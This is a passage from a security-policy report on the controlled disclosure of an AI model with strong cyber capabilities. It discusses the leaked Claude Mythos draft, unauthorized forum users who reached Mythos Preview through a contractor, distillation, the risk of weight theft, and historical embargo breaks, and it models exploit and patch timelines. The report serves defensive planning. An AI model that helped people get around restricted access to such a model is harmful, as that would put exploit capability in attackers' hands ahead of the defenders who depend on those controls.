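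The warning should name the affected products or algorithms, or at least the broad family, and also list what is safe. The list of what is safe is less risky to publish and sometimes more useful, as the mix-up over the lattice paper showed. If the developer has to withhold the names, it should say so and recommend a stopgap that works whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

Instructions need to fit the people who will follow them. A network operator can list where it uses encryption, a software maker can add support for the new standards, and someone at home only needs to leave automatic updates on. The NSA wrote mainly for classified and military networks and their suppliers, so other readers had to work out which parts applied to them.

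They also need a deadline. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI aimed for the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline. The US deadline was also unclear. Matishak and Martin report that federal agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for the most important systems, but Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. A small company can't tell from this whether it is late. A better warning would rank data by how long it must stay secret, so that medical records and diplomatic messages move before a shop's daily orders.

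Finally, the public should know when to expect more information. NIST promised a revised timetable soon, but neither the agencies nor the companies gave a date for naming the algorithms. They could have promised monthly updates, even if there was nothing new to report, and listed the events that would make them publish sooner, such as evidence of an attack or another laboratory announcing the same result.

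## How leaks undermine the preparation of defenders

A developer that informs governments, partners and the public in a planned order has to keep the capability secret from each group until its turn. Defenders gain a head start only if they learn of the capability, or get the model, before attackers do. A leak removes that head start by informing everyone at once, while defenders still have more steps to finish than attackers.

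The argument that leaks undermine defenders' preparation is much stronger for a leaked model than for a leaked announcement. A leaked model gives attackers the same tool that was supposed to put defenders ahead, but they can't use an announcement to break into anything. In spring 2026, an Anthropic announcement leaked, and the company then lost control of access to the model itself on a small scale.

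### The leaked draft of March 2026

Anthropic published its blog through a content management system, software that stores a website's text, images and documents. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open, without a login, to anyone who knew how to request them. Many were leftover images such as logos and banners. Others described a private retreat for European chief executives, and one was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos.

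Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge each found and reviewed documents from the collection. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on March 26. Anthropic closed the files to the public, and Fortune published two articles that night. A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that Anthropic's AI tools were not involved.

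The leaked draft already had headings and a publication date. In it, Anthropic claimed that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities," as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic therefore planned to start with selected organizations, "giving them a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases." It also planned to share what it learned about the risks to help defenders prepare. The leak revealed this plan for controlled disclosure while Anthropic was still carrying it out.

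Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of early customers. It called the model "a step change" and said it was being deliberate about the release. In its statements to Fortune, the company described the model and explained the mistake but gave defenders no advice.

Security companies' shares fell the next day. Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment company, reported that by mid-afternoon in London CrowdStrike was down 5.4 percent, Palo Alto Networks 5.5 percent and Tenable 8.3 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported falls of between 5 and 11 percent across seven security companies and explained that investors feared AI would reduce demand for ordinary security products. The leak probably just brought this reaction forward. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic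 AI Collaboration* describes another sell-off in April, after Anthropic had announced the model as it intended.

That announcement, the launch of Project Glasswing, came on April 7, twelve days after the leak.

### What the leak cost defenders

Anthropic lost control of the order in which people heard about Mythos. Its early customers already knew about the model, and many Glasswing partners used it for several weeks before April 7, so some of them probably had it when the story broke. Anthropic also privately warned senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks more likely, though it is unclear when. Most other software makers, maintainers and governments learned about the model from the press, at the same time as any attackers following the news.

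Defenders also learned about the model without instructions. In March, a hospital's security manager had only an alarming sentence from an unfinished draft and no way to check it. The draft used two names, Mythos and Capybara, apparently for the same model. Journalists and stock analysts did most of the explaining for twelve days, until April 7, when Anthropic could present a program for partners, money for open-source maintainers, and examples of flaws that already had patches.

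The leak did not give attackers the model, so they had the same tools on March 27 as the day before. It also didn't interrupt the search for flaws. Anthropic had begun scanning open-source code by February, and *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 zero-days in testing.

No public evidence connects an attack to the leak. Such evidence would be hard to get, since attackers rarely explain their timing. But there are also reasons to think the effect was small. Fortune (2026) reported in April that most analysts thought existing public models could already carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes in minutes. Anyone who wanted to attack with AI already had tools for it and did not need to know about the better, upcoming model described in the draft blog post. Rival developers may have learned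 more from the leak, but OpenAI was reportedly already working on its own cyber system and planning to release it in phases.

Some of the attention to the leak may have helped defenders by warning them. Higgins (2026) described security professionals reviewing the leaked information within five days and worrying about what attackers could do with such a model. On this view, a company that was never going to be a Glasswing partner heard up to twelve days sooner than it otherwise would have that stronger attacks were coming. That was too little time to replace old equipment, but enough to decide who could approve an emergency patch.

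This view has some merit, but it is a stronger argument for earlier briefings than for excusing the leak. If a general warning was useful to thousands of companies and gave attackers little, Anthropic could have deliberately issued one in March, with the advice that the leak lacked.

### When the flaws themselves leak

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a list of unfixed flaws from Anthropic or a Glasswing partner, but the rates Landolt and colleagues used give an idea of the damage such a theft could do.

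Suppose a software maker uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw, and the report on it leaks the same day. The maker still needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 6.9 weeks, to write, test and ship a patch. An attacker with Opus 4.6 no longer has to find the flaw and needs 1/0.14, or about 7.1 weeks, to write an exploit, so the two would finish at almost the same time. But if the report includes a working exploit, as some of Anthropic's do, the attacker can use it immediately and has almost seven weeks before the patch ships.

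Two famous embargoes on flaws in ordinary software broke at different stages of this process. In early 2008, researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a web address into the number computers use to reach the site. An attacker could make a DNS server store a false number, so that people who typed their bank's address correctly would still arrive at a fake site.

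Kaminsky met secretly with software makers in March, and they released patches together on July 8. The patches made many kinds of forged answers harder to slip in, so comparing the old and new code did not immediately reveal the flaw he had found. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until August 6, when he would explain the flaw at a conference. This would give network operators 29 days to install the patches.

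They got 13 days. On July 21, the researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess about the flaw that was largely right. The security firm Matasano, whose staff knew the details, then posted a full explanation. Matasano soon removed it, but others had copied it, and exploit code was public within two days. Kaminsky ran a website where people could test their DNS server. In the first days after the patch, 86 percent of those who used it had a vulnerable server, and by July 24, 52 percent still did. Before the end of the month, attackers had used the flaw to redirect some customers of an AT&T server in Texas.

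The embargo lasted much longer for Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of computer processors that let a program read data belonging to other programs, such as passwords. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on June 1, 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to announce them on January 9, 2018. Linux developers had to make some of the repairs in public code. Outsiders noticed large, urgent changes with little explanation and began to work out the reason. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on January 2, and Google and the other researchers released the details the next day, six days early.

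The six lost days were a small part of an embargo of more than seven months, and the biggest companies had most of their patches ready. Companies and agencies outside the embargo fared much worse. Smaller cloud providers learned from the press that their customers might be able to read each other's data. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, also learned of the problem from the press because Intel had not told it. Some early patches made computers crash or fail to start, but the six lost days can hardly explain faults in updates that Intel had been preparing for months. No confirmed attacks came to light in the weeks that followed.

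| | DNS flaw, 2008 | Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned secrecy | 29 days after the patch | 222 days after the first report |
| Time lost | 16 days | 6 days |
| State of the patches | Released, but many servers lacked them | Mostly ready at the largest companies |
| How outsiders learned | A correct guess, then a mistaken post | Repairs to public Linux code |
| Known attacks soon after | Yes | None confirmed |

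The comparison can't prove that the extra days made the difference, because the DNS flaw was also much easier to exploit. But it suggests that the length of an embargo matters less than how much defenders have finished when the secret leaks. A leak of Meltdown and Spectre before anyone had a patch would have been far worse.

Both secrets also began to come out through inference. Experts knew roughly where to look and worked out the rest from the patches or from other people's behavior, much as Valsorda did in December 2026 with the NSA's list of algorithms. This is a problem for large early-access programs, because outsiders can draw conclusions when fifty companies suddenly release several times their usual number of patches, even if every employee keeps quiet.

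### The unauthorized users of Mythos Preview

Someone with access to the model can search for flaws that nobody has catalogued. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They had gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced that it would restrict the model. Bloomberg based its report on documentation and a person familiar with the matter.

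*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's finding that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic, and that the group still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

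The users apparently did no harm. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) states that they had not used the model for cybersecurity. But defenders were relying on their restraint. An outsider who wanted exploits could have had two weeks to collect them, and would have kept them after the account was closed.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, "It was bound to happen." He estimated that thousands of people across the participating companies probably had access. His point about numbers is sound, although this leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, not a partner. A program that vets its members carefully can still leak through the suppliers who help run it.

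The April incident is weak evidence that China has breached the model, though China may well have tried. Lindner concluded that if a random online group could breach it, China must already have done so. But a member of that group already had some legitimate access, an advantage that most intelligence services would have to work for.

An outsider with enough access can also copy part of what a model has learned. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this with American models through millions of requests. One of the six is Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3. The advisory refers only to "variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini, and Grok," so it doesn't establish that anyone copied Mythos Preview. Still,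 distillation makes leaked access more serious, because someone who can send enough requests could end up with a model that the original developer can't switch off.

### If the weights got out

The simple argument would apply best to theft of the weights, because attackers could then keep the model permanently. No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen the weights of Mythos Preview or its successors.

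Anthropic's other security lapses are a reason to plan for this possibility. On March 31, five days after the story about the draft, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had accidentally published about 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool. The code controls how the tool uses the model but does not contain the model. Anthropic again blamed human error. Paz, who also reviewed this leak, thought the code could help skilled attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models and look for ways around the safeguards.

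In October, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers reached sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and Slack messages. Anthropic said they did not reach source code or model weights. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and shut off the access the same day.

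The weights seem to have had better protection than the office systems, which is the right priority. But ordinary messages and calendars also contain details of a controlled disclosure plan, so a thief who can't steal the model might still find out which companies have it, when the announcement will be, or what a maintainer said about an unfixed flaw.

### A leak after three weeks

The rates from Landolt and colleagues also allow an estimate of how much of a head start remains after the model leaks. Suppose the developer gives Mythos Preview to defenders and plans to keep it from attackers for 24 weeks, but everyone gets it after three weeks.

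For those three weeks, the attacker uses Opus 4.6, with a 22 percent chance each week of finding a flaw and, once it has found one, a 14 percent chance each week of turning it into an exploit. At the end of the third week, there is a 47 percent chance that the attacker has found nothing, a 44 percent chance that it has found the flaw but has no exploit, and an 8 percent chance that it has a working exploit. With Mythos Preview, the attacker then needs 7.1 more weeks on average if it has found nothing, and 3.8 if it has found only the flaw. The average across all three cases is about 5.1 more weeks. The first three weeks add slightly less than three to this average, because the attacker sometimes finishes early. The exploit is therefore ready after about 8.0 weeks on average, while the defender's patch still ships after 10.2.

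The table repeats the calculation for other dates.

| When attackers get the model | Exploit ready (weeks) | Patch ships (weeks) | Chance the exploit is ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, no head start | 7.1 | 10.2 | 69% |
| After 3 weeks | 8.0 | 10.2 | 62% |
| After 6 weeks | 9.0 | 10.2 | 54% |
| After 12 weeks | 10.4 | 10.2 | 46% |
| After 24 weeks, as planned | 11.5 | 10.2 | 45% |

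A leak after three weeks removes most of the benefit, because the shortened window delays the average exploit by only about one week, compared with 4.4 weeks for the full window. The average exploit arrives later than the average patch only if the secret lasts roughly 11 weeks or more. A leak after that does little harm in the race between exploits and patches, because most of the race is already over.

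These figures assume a single flaw that both sides start looking for in the first week, and an attacker that keeps any progress it made with the older model. They also assume that every attacker gets full use of the new model as soon as it leaks. A leak to a few people, like the one in April, would hurt far fewer defenders. If the partners had been using Mythos Preview for about three weeks by April 7, the three-week row would have applied to an attacker in that group's position, but only for the software it chose to attack.

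Two other simplifications make a late leak look less harmful than it is. The calculation assumes that defenders start on every flaw in the first week, but real defenders start on some later. A company that first scans a program in week 10 has only two weeks' lead on that program if the model leaks in week 12. The calculation also stops when the patch ships, so it omits the weeks when users are still installing the patch and attackers can study it for clues to the flaw.

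The March leak has no row of its own because it changed neither side's model. Its harm in this calculation is therefore zero, and any real harm came from attackers hurrying or defenders misunderstanding the news.

### Preparing for a leak

A developer can make leaks less likely by keeping fewer copies of sensitive material and limiting access to it. A draft announcement doesn't need to be in the public website's storage two weeks early, and a contractor who works on one part of a model's development rarely needs access to the finished model. After the model's weights, flaw reports need the most protection, because each one may contain an exploit. A company can keep them separate from its ordinary office messages and delete its working copies once the patch is out.

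New files should also be private by default. In March, each document was public unless someone remembered to hide it, so a single lapse was enough to expose it. Had files been private by default, the same lapse would only have delayed a blog post. A hard-to-guess address is no substitute for access controls because, as Nolan points out, AI coding tools can now search exposed files and work out naming patterns much faster than a person could.

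Some leaks will happen anyway, so the developer needs to prepare a statement in advance. Google and the other researchers could publish one day after The Register's story because they had already written up Meltdown and Spectre. Anthropic had a nearly finished announcement in March, but the leak came before the company was ready to publish it. A short statement for defenders could have been kept separate from the product launch. It would explain what the model can do, who has it, whether attackers can use it, and what network operators should do that week. The developer can add the details of the leak when it happens.

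The developer also needs an up-to-date list of whom to call, including security contacts at the main software makers, maintainers of the most widely used open-source projects, CISA and its foreign counterparts, and the industry groups that pass warnings to hospitals, banks and utilities. US-CERT's experience in 2018 shows how easily a large company can leave out an obvious recipient. Since a leak may involve the company's own email or chat, it should keep a copy of the list outside those systems.

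The most useful preparation is to agree on a rule for when to abandon the planned order and brief everyone at once. Without one, staff may spend the first day arguing about whether the leak is serious enough, and people who want to protect the launch date will have a reason to say no. A credible journalist asking for comment on an accurate document should be enough to trigger the rule. Fortune contacted Anthropic before publishing, so for at least a short period the company knew the news was coming and most defenders did not.

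The briefing should match what leaked. If only the model's existence is public, a general warning and the prepared advice are enough, and the developer can keep the model restricted. If flaw reports have leaked, the developer should tell the makers of the affected products within hours and treat the flaws as though attackers were already using them. Anthropic's disclosure policy already has a seven-day target for flaws under attack. If an outsider has used the model, the developer should cut off the access, check the logs for any flaws the outsider found, and report those to the makers first.

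Once attackers have stolen a model's weights and can run it themselves, restricting access mainly holds back defenders. The developer should then give many more defenders access as quickly as it can, even if it has to relax its usual checks. It would still need to be fairly sure that the theft was real, because otherwise a false claim of a leak would be an easy way to get a restricted model released. One person with the authority to decide, and a deputy for weekends, could settle that faster than a committee.
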